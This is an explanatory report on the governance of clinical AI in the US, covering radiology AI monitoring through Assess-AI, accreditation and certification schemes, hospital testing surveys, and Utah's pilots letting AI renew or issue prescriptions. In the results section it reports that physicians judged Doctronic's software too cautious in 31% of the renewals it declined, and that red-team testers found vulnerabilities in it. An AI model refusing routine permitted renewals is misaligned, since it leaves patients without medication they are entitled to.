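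The College calls the parameter an educational tool and cautions against using it in litigation, citing an Iowa decision that accepted the same disclaimer for one of its older standards. But it also cites the Arizona case about the unreported x-ray findings, in which one appellate judge wrote that specialty guidelines are useful in determining the standard of care. An expert witness could therefore still rely on the parameter. Plaintiffs may also want to use the College's statement that practices and their physicians "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for care involving AI. The AMA is asking legislators to relieve physicians of part of that liability.

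The parameter also met one requirement for formal accreditation, in which peers review a site's images, staff, equipment and policies. In *The Road Map for ACR Practice Accreditation for Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, Larson, Bhargavan-Chatfield and colleagues (2025) planned to start an AI accreditation program in about 2027 and retire ARCH-AI afterward. They said the College first needed a practice parameter, enough departments with experience of the technology, and enough qualified reviewers, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*.

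The plan also needed approval from the College's council. Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* gave spring 2027 as the expected date for that approval, but Imaging Technology News has since reported a launch in December 2026, which would be earlier. It is too early to know how many departments will apply or how often reviewers will reject them. Congress made accreditation a condition of payment for outpatient CT and MRI, but no law appears to do the same for AI. Until a law or insurers require accreditation, a department that fails can keep using its AI tools.

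### How Assess-AI compares the software with the radiologist

A site can attest that it monitors its tools without doing it well. The College introduced Assess-AI in late 2024 to give departments a standard method, which the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* and Coombs and colleagues describe:

1. Software at the hospital collects the AI's result, the text of the radiologist's report, the patient's demographics, and details of the scan such as the equipment and protocol. The hospital removes identifying information other than the date of the scan.
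2. A commercial language model reads the report and answers a narrow question, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding inside the skull.
3. The registry compares that answer with the AI's result. The case is concordant if they match and discordant if they don't.
4. The hospital sees its concordance rate over time on a dashboard, beside national figures and those of similar facilities.
5. A reviewer at the hospital can open a discordant case, look at the images, the report and the AI's output, and work out why they disagree.

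The College calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has labeled the case for the registry. It acknowledges that language models can invent findings or be overconfident. A model that has to answer yes or no could easily misclassify a report that mentions an old bleed but no new one. The radiologist's own mistakes, including any that the AI contributed to, also affect the comparison.

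Drift would appear as a change in concordance. The department can filter the results by scanner and software version to find the source, such as an upgrade to one machine. It can then discuss adjustments with its IT staff and the vendor, and record what they did. Coombs and colleagues point out that such records show that the organization took reasonable care. They could also be used in court as evidence of negligence if the hospital saw a drop on its dashboard and did nothing.

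Assess-AI covers at least 12 uses, including brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and breast density, according to the American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. In July 2026 the college was still working on a way to assess models that draft whole reports.

### Example: a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 84%

A tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on chest CT might flag 92% of the scans that show a clot. If a change in how the department acquires its images lowered that to 84%, the tool would miss twice as many clots, 16% instead of 8%.

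| | Large department | Small department |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that show a clot, per year | 500 | 40 |
| Clots the tool misses per year at 92% | 40 | About 3 |
| Clots the tool misses per year at 84% | 80 | About 6 |
| Time to collect 100 scans that show a clot | About ten weeks | Two and a half years |

Most of these patients only wait longer, because radiologists still read every scan.

The last row matters because a department needs about 100 positive scans to distinguish drift from chance. In ten positive scans, the tool would miss an average of 0.8 clots before the change and 1.6 after it, a difference too small to detect reliably. If the department investigates whenever the tool misses at least 13 clots in 100 positive scans, a tool that still had 92% sensitivity would cause a false alarm about 6% of the time, and the weakened tool would trigger an investigation about 83% of the time.

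By the time either department has its 100 scans, the tool has missed about eight more clots than it would have before, but the small department takes about 12 times as long to find this out.

Overall concordance would be an even weaker warning sign, because most scans show no clot. If one scan in ten shows a clot and the tool wrongly flags 5% of the clot-free scans, concordance falls only from 94.7% to 93.9%. A department should therefore look separately at the scans that radiologists reported as positive.

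Departments can run some checks without waiting for new cases. Assess-AI records changes in equipment, protocols and software, and a department can retest the AI tool whenever one occurs. Before a vendor's update goes live, the department can run the new version on 100 stored scans with confirmed clots and see within a day how many it detects. Stored scans are less useful after a scanner upgrade because they were taken before it.

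If 25 small departments used the same version of the tool and pooled their results, they would collect 100 positive scans in about five weeks. The pooled results would expose a bad software update that affected all of them, but probably not a fault in one department's scanner, because normal results from the other 24 would hide it.

### The Joint Commission, the Coalition for Health AI and the AMA toolkit

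The Joint Commission evaluates more than 23,000 health care organizations and programs (Joint Commission, 2025), so it has far more leverage over hospitals than any medical association does. In June 2025 it partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded to promote responsible use of AI. That September they issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*.

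*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes non-binding guidance on governance, privacy, transparency, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that the guidance also covers local validation and monitoring, which hospitals can fit into their existing processes.

In 2026 the Joint Commission launched an AI certification for hospitals and health systems. Its standards cover governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certification is voluntary and does not validate individual products. A hospital could therefore be certified while using a poor AI tool, as long as it had a sound process for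 discovering the problem.

Hospitals do not need the Joint Commission's AI certification to be accredited. Those without Joint Commission accreditation can also apply for the certification, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. If the Joint Commission added even two of the certification's requirements, such as an inventory of tools and local testing, to its accreditation standards, most American hospitals would have to comply. It does not appear to have done so as of December 2026.

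Because accreditation is voluntary, hospitals can also choose among accreditors. URAC, another accreditor, announced its own health care AI accreditation in 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification* (2025). Competition may improve the programs, but a hospital that mainly wants the credential has reason to choose the least demanding one.

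Two free-standing guides explain how to build the governance that certifiers look for. CHAI's playbooks, which more than 100 health care organizations helped to write, cover eight elements, including risk assessments and the management of outside vendors. The AMA's toolkit, *Governance for Augmented Intelligence*, sets out eight steps:

1. Make executives accountable for AI and give them a structure to work in.
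2. Form a working group to settle priorities, processes and policies.
3. Assess existing policies.
4. Write policies for AI.
5. Define how staff propose projects and how the organization evaluates vendors.
6. Update the usual planning and implementation processes.
7. Set up oversight and monitoring.
8. Prepare the organization and its staff for AI.

This advice is sensible for a health system, though most of it concerns committees and policies. In a three-physician practice, the same three people would have to act as the executives, the working group and the users, and they would still lack the data that step 7 requires. The AMA does not check whether anyone follows the steps.

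### How many hospitals test their tools

The best-known study of what hospitals do, published in *Health Affairs* in 2025 by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues, found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those hospitals got models from the developer of their electronic health record. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. About 25% of all US hospitals were therefore using models without having reported a local accuracy check, and about 36% without having reported a local bias check.

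The hospitals reported these answers themselves, and the answers do not show how careful the tests were. The consequences of skipping a test also depend on what the model is used for. MedTech Dive reports that 92% of the hospitals with models used them to predict how inpatients would fare, while about half used them for scheduling. The study predates the federal duty to look for bias in clinical tools, which took effect in May 2025.

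*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a newer survey report from the federal health IT office (ASTP/ONC), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Most hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and bias and did some evaluation or monitoring after installation. Hospitals may have improved since Nong's study, which found that a minority tested for bias, but different counting methods in the two surveys could explain part of the change.

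Neither survey shows how well radiology departments monitor software that reads images. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring AI, largely because many of their projects were still in early validation. Participants commonly evaluated a tool by manually comparing its results with past radiology reports, which is roughly what Assess-AI automates.

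### Rich and poor hospitals

Hospitals were more likely to test predictive AI models locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a health system or built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The link with building models is not surprising, because a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one.

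Stanford Health Care is near the top of that range. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that requires specific actions when a system does not behave as intended and informs decisions about which systems to update, modify or shut down. Many hospitals have no one with the time to write such a plan or carry it out.

Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were slower to adopt predictive AI, according to ASTP/ONC. Slower adoption protects their patients from untested tools but also denies them the benefits of good ones. The hospitals that do adopt predictive AI often buy an off-the-shelf product, which Nong told the University of Minnesota may not reflect the needs of local patients. Hospitals whose patients differ most from those in the developer's data may therefore be the least able to check whether the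 difference affects how well the product works.

### Whether small practices can afford monitoring

The obvious objection to all these programs is that large academic centers designed them and small practices cannot afford to follow them. The radiologist Bibb Allen made this point about validation some years ago, when he described the IT teams at many community hospitals as "maxed out" (Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms*). Small departments also face a statistical problem that money alone cannot solve. In the drift example, they would see too few patients with blood clots to detect a change in performance reliably.

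A shared registry is the most promising remedy. The American College of Radiology says it charges the smallest practices $1,500 and the largest $12,500 for its Assess-AI registry, plus a one-time registration fee of $500 for newcomers. The fee is small compared with the staff time needed to connect the systems and review discordant cases. The College's impact report shows that only 24 facilities had joined by the end of 2025, although more than 2,500 already had its data-sharing software. The registry was only a year old, but the gap suggests that neither the fee nor installing the software is the main obstacle. A busy department has little reason to start monitoring if it isn't required to.

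CHAI plans something similar for AI in general. Health systems would share results on agreed measures through its national registry of model descriptions, so a rural hospital could look up how a tool performs elsewhere. But the hospitals with staff to submit results may be the well-funded ones, and their results may not show how well a tool would work for a rural hospital's patients. Regional networks, which the radiologists' interview study recommends for small hospitals, could produce more relevant comparisons because neighboring hospitals often serve similar populations.

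The Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that it had avoided being too prescriptive so that each organization could decide what safe use means in its own setting. This makes certification achievable for a small hospital, but it also makes the certificate harder for patients to interpret, because one certified hospital might monitor every result while another holds a yearly meeting.

A better way to reduce the work of monitoring is to base the amount on how dangerous an undetected error would be. A tool that only moves scans up a queue needs less monitoring than one whose negative result ends the investigation. A small practice could concentrate on monitoring the second kind of tool, or decline to buy it.

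Small sites can also ask the vendor to monitor the tool as part of the license. The vendor has data from many customers and the expertise to analyze it, but it would be evaluating its own product. The site should at least keep its own record of what the tool flagged and what the radiologist reported, so that someone else can check the vendor's figures.

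## Utah's AI prescribing pilots and the medical associations' response

Clinicians review the output of most clinical AI before anyone acts on it, but Utah is testing software that may eventually prescribe without that review. Doctronic, a health chatbot company, has been renewing prescriptions there since January 2026, and Nolla Health began issuing new prescriptions for acne on October 5. Both operate under temporary agreements that suspend parts of the state's licensing law. The pilots challenge the associations' premise that AI only assists a physician.

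### How the two pilots work

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the first word of its title, sets out the steps of a renewal:

1. The patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
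3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for anything more recent. If the dose has changed, a Utah-licensed physician takes over.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or refers the case to a physician.

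The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can also ask for a human at any point. The software may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore.

The list of about 190 drugs includes statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. It excludes injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). But the memorandum also proposed requiring recent laboratory results for three blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Experts had vetted the list before launch, so it is evidently hard to decide which renewals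 are routine.

Nolla's pilot lasts a year and covers only topical treatments, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). These drugs are mostly less dangerous than the ones Doctronic's AI renews, but the task is harder because Nolla's AI has to determine whether the patient has acne, while a renewal continues a clinician's earlier decision. Rosacea can look like acne, and some acne treatments irritate it.

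In both pilots, physicians review less over time. The figures for Nolla come from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted prescriptions | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | New prescriptions for topical acne treatments |
| Physician approves each one first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
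| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
| Price | $4 per renewal | From $4.99 a month |

Dinsmore describes Doctronic's first stage differently, as 250 renewals for each class of drug. That would be much safer than 250 patients spread over 190 drugs, which is little more than one patient per drug. With so few, physicians might never check a renewal of some drugs before the software starts issuing those renewals on its own.

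The first stage satisfies the physician-in-the-loop rules of the AMA and the World Medical Association, but the later stages do not.

### What Utah waived and who is liable

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive a rule only if the industry's regulator agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescribing, that regulator is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

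The division agreed not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for approved renewals. Nor will it discipline physicians who serve only as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. Physicians normally answer to the licensing authorities for prescriptions in their names, but once the software works alone, nobody will face professional discipline for an ordinary bad renewal. The state's main sanction is to cancel the agreement, which it can do at any time and for any reason.

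Unlike other telehealth providers in Utah, Doctronic also doesn't have to give patients a medical record, although it must log every decision. A patient's regular doctor may therefore learn about a renewal only from the patient or the pharmacy.

Utah did not waive anyone's right to sue. A patient can seek any remedy from Doctronic that the law allows, and the company must cover the state's losses from claims arising out of the pilot. But when the AI office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May 2026, four months after launch, they still included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also denied any doctor-patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

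The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and required the company to submit its terms for review before starting. These requirements largely match the AMA's position on developers of autonomous AI.

### The medical board's objection

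On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The board had learned about the pilot only after it went live, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician still approved every renewal. They also reminded members that the board is advisory and should conduct its business in public meetings. The reply was reasonable about the first stage, but the board was concerned that the software would later act without a physician, and a physician's approval in April is little evidence of how safe that would be. The AI office has since set up a joint working group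 with the board.

One of the critics' main complaints was that Doctronic does not see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not that a patient's kidneys have worsened or that a hospital stopped a drug last month. The office considered requiring access to the record, or a free telehealth visit for patients whose record Doctronic could not obtain. In May it instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other and ask those who decline why.

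The office reasonably argued for the softer rule on the grounds that many ordinary renewals also involve little information. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. But the office acknowledged that emergency doctors can examine the patient, that a local pharmacist may know them, and that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

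### Results so far

Doctronic's pilot had no reported serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where physicians disagreed with the software, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, but the office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

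Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the software declined to renew, physicians thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time.

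At these rates, the software would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would accept about 655 of them and question 65. The second physician would also question about 22 of those 65. The physicians usually objected because information was missing, so these 22 renewals would not necessarily harm patients. But the 97% figure is generous, since it counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it.

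The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic and saw the software's recommendation. Experiments have shown that physicians easily go along with AI advice. The state has started an independent review, which should be more informative if the reviewers don't know what the software decided.

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage in August 2026. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors remained in the loop but the AI was "doing all the work". The pilot had therefore shown how often physicians agree with the software, but not what happens when they stop checking its decisions first. The agreement's initial term ended in October and could be extended once, by up to a year. Nolla's pilot is too new to have produced useful results.

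### The associations' response, June to November 2026

**June.** The AMA's House of Delegates adopted policy in June under which AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", in the words of the AMA. In a separate action, delegates accepted that autonomous and semiautonomous tools might diagnose, prescribe or manage care, but set conditions that they want written into law. As Henry reports, such tools should:

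- work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician
- respect continuity of care
- have transparent, auditable data showing that they are safe and effective
- be subject to appropriate regulation, including on liability and documentation
- comply with the AMA's other AI policies.

The first condition matters most. Doctronic would fail it even while its own physicians approve every renewal, because those physicians are not treating the patient. A family doctor could meet the condition by letting similar software renew prescriptions for the practice's patients under agreed rules. That would keep the doctor informed but would not help patients who have no doctor.

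Delegates also ordered a study of licensing for AI. The American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution one member had submitted to the section for private practice physicians, went further. It proposed a model law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling AI "providers" to obtain licenses. The proposal targeted the wrong body, because state legislatures decide who can hold a license.

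In August, the AMA worked with the Digital Medicine Society to publish a framework listing five enduring responsibilities of physicians, including human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). It came with a roadmap for other clinicians, patients, policymakers and insurers (Medical Economics, 2026, *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace*). The framework doesn't settle which tasks physicians could safely give up, and prescription renewals are a strong candidate.

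On October 1, four days before Nolla's launch, six organizations issued a joint statement on the role of augmented intelligence in health care. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) lists the signatories as the AMA, the American College of Physicians, the American College of Surgeons, the American Academy of Family Physicians, the American Academy of Pediatrics, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. Together they represent the doctors who handle most routine renewals, but none has authority over Utah's agreements.

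**October 13.** Agentic AI carries out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision. Under the AMA's framework for governing it, such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence. The framework also includes four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). This is the most flexible position the AMA has taken, because it allows that an AI system might one day have clinical authority.

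In November, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policy that AI cannot hold a physician's license. An AMA headline read "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI", and an AMA press release described a clear line between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine.

The October and November positions are compatible if AI can gain authority over particular tasks while a physician remains responsible for the patient. But under the October position, good results in Utah should lead the AMA to accept more autonomy, while the November position rules out a license whatever the results.

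The AMA's November policy also does little to address Utah's pilots, because the state agreed not to enforce the rules that require a license against Doctronic and Nolla, rather than licensing them. A state could therefore let software prescribe without violating the policy.

### The case for letting AI prescribe

The strongest argument for the pilots is access to care. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. The AI office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. New patients in large US cities wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment, according to survey data that Doctronic cited (Medical Economics, 2026). A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets during that wait may go without them. Utah has also signed an agreement with Legion Health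 for prescription renewals in mental health care. The Utah Department of Commerce says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to that care.

Supporters sometimes overstate what faster renewals can do. Pavelle pointed to 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States from patients not taking their medication, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. That difficulty includes being unable to afford the drug, which faster renewals would do little to fix. Doctronic also requires an existing prescription and periodic visits to a clinician, so it can keep patients on treatment only if they can still see a clinician.

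The low-risk argument is convincing for many of the drugs. A person who has taken the same antihistamine for ten years gains little from a physician's signature. The argument is weaker for blood thinners, because a new drug interaction can cause dangerous bleeding. A good policy would treat riskier drugs differently, and Utah has begun to do so by proposing extra screening and scheduled physician visits for them.

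Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and his coauthors made a more ambitious argument in a *JAMA* essay in August. They argued that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatment, and that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. They expected superior autonomous AI to be ready for some real workflows by 2030.

AMA chief executive John Whyte asked in reply whether people would want a language model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency room. Most probably would not, but nobody in Utah is proposing that. Whyte also told Owens that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which is "an art". That defense could backfire, because a company can argue that its software doesn't need a license for a task that is not the practice of medicine.

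Some want to make AI autonomy permanent. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, Texas, has drafted model state legislation for an autonomous AI provider. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 is a bill to explore letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs.

A license for AI would have some advantages over a waiver, because the state could set an entrance standard, require insurance and revoke the license. But medical licensing assumes a person whose abilities change slowly and who fears losing a career. A company can replace an AI model overnight, and the same fault can affect thousands of patients before anyone notices. Any license would need to cover a particular version and set of tasks, which would make it more like approval of a medical device than a physician's license.

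### Whether the associations are protecting physicians' income

Critics can also accuse the associations of protecting their members' income. A $4 renewal competes with an office visit, and the AMA has long opposed independent practice by nurse practitioners, who would also widen access. Because the AMA opposes letting either nurse practitioners or software work alone, it needs better evidence than if it objected only to unproven software.

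The associations respond that they are protecting patients. In an op-ed on Utah's pilot for *The Salt Lake Tribune*, Whyte wrote that patients must be able to trust that these technologies are safe, effective and subject to meaningful oversight. There is some support for this, since Utah later proposed changes to the drug list after members of its medical and pharmacy boards raised specific concerns. Refilling prescriptions is also often unpaid work that many physicians would be glad to lose, so income explains opposition to autonomous diagnosis better than opposition to renewals.

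The companies also have financial motives. Doctronic sells video visits with physicians for $39, and patients who come for a renewal may buy one. Nolla may advertise products to its patients if it labels the advertisements and discloses any sponsorship. In its letter, the medical board warned against letting financial motives override patient safety, and state officials replied that Utah has no interest in any company's profits.

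### Laws against AI posing as a licensed clinician

California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, extends older laws against posing as a licensed clinician to companies that develop or deploy AI. Their software and advertising may not use titles, letters or phrases that falsely imply a health care license or suggest that the software's advice comes from a licensed person. Each prohibited use is a separate violation.

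Each profession's licensing board enforces the law. The Medical Board of California would handle a chatbot that signs its messages "M.D.", and the nursing board would handle one that introduces itself as a nurse. The boards' authority over developers is new, and it is unclear whether any board has used it yet. Oregon has a narrower law that bars AI from using nurses' titles.

AB 489 does not limit what the software does, so a company can remove the white coat and the title "Dr." from its chatbot and let it give the same advice. It can also be hard to judge whether a product implies that a doctor is answering. The name "Doctronic" suggests a doctor, but the company's Utah agreement requires it to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, and users must acknowledge this before a renewal begins. A user who has done so would find it hard to claim that they thought a physician was answering.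 Utah left its disclosure laws fully in force for the pilot.

### What evidence would support each side

Supporters of the pilots would have a good case if they could show that AI renewals were unsafe no more often than renewals by ordinary practices, as judged by independent physicians who hadn't seen the software's decisions, and that patients spent fewer days without their medication. Comparing users with non-users won't show whether the AI service reduced those days, because people who seek it out may be younger, healthier or more organized. The state could instead randomly offer some eligible patients an AI renewal and others the usual route.

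The associations' case would be stronger if patients came to harm that their own physician would probably have prevented. For example, a patient's kidney function might have fallen since the last prescription, with the decline recorded in the medical record but not in the pharmacy data. Their case would also be stronger if easy renewals led patients to skip checkups, or if most users already had a doctor and used the service only for convenience. Evidence that most users already had a doctor would weaken the argument that the service improves access to care, but it wouldn't show that the software is dangerous.

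A clean record in the early stages would be only limited evidence of safety. If physicians find no dangerous prescriptions among Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none among the first 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%, which would be tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin but not for a blood thinner.

The later samples are an even weaker check. Suppose Doctronic renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and two are dangerous. Physicians who review a random 10% would see a dangerous one about every five months, and might not recognize it, because they would see only what the patient told the chatbot. Doctronic has to report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who faints at home may never connect it with a renewal two months earlier. Linking the renewals to hospital admissions and later laboratory results would reveal much more,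 and the state could require this before letting the software work alone.
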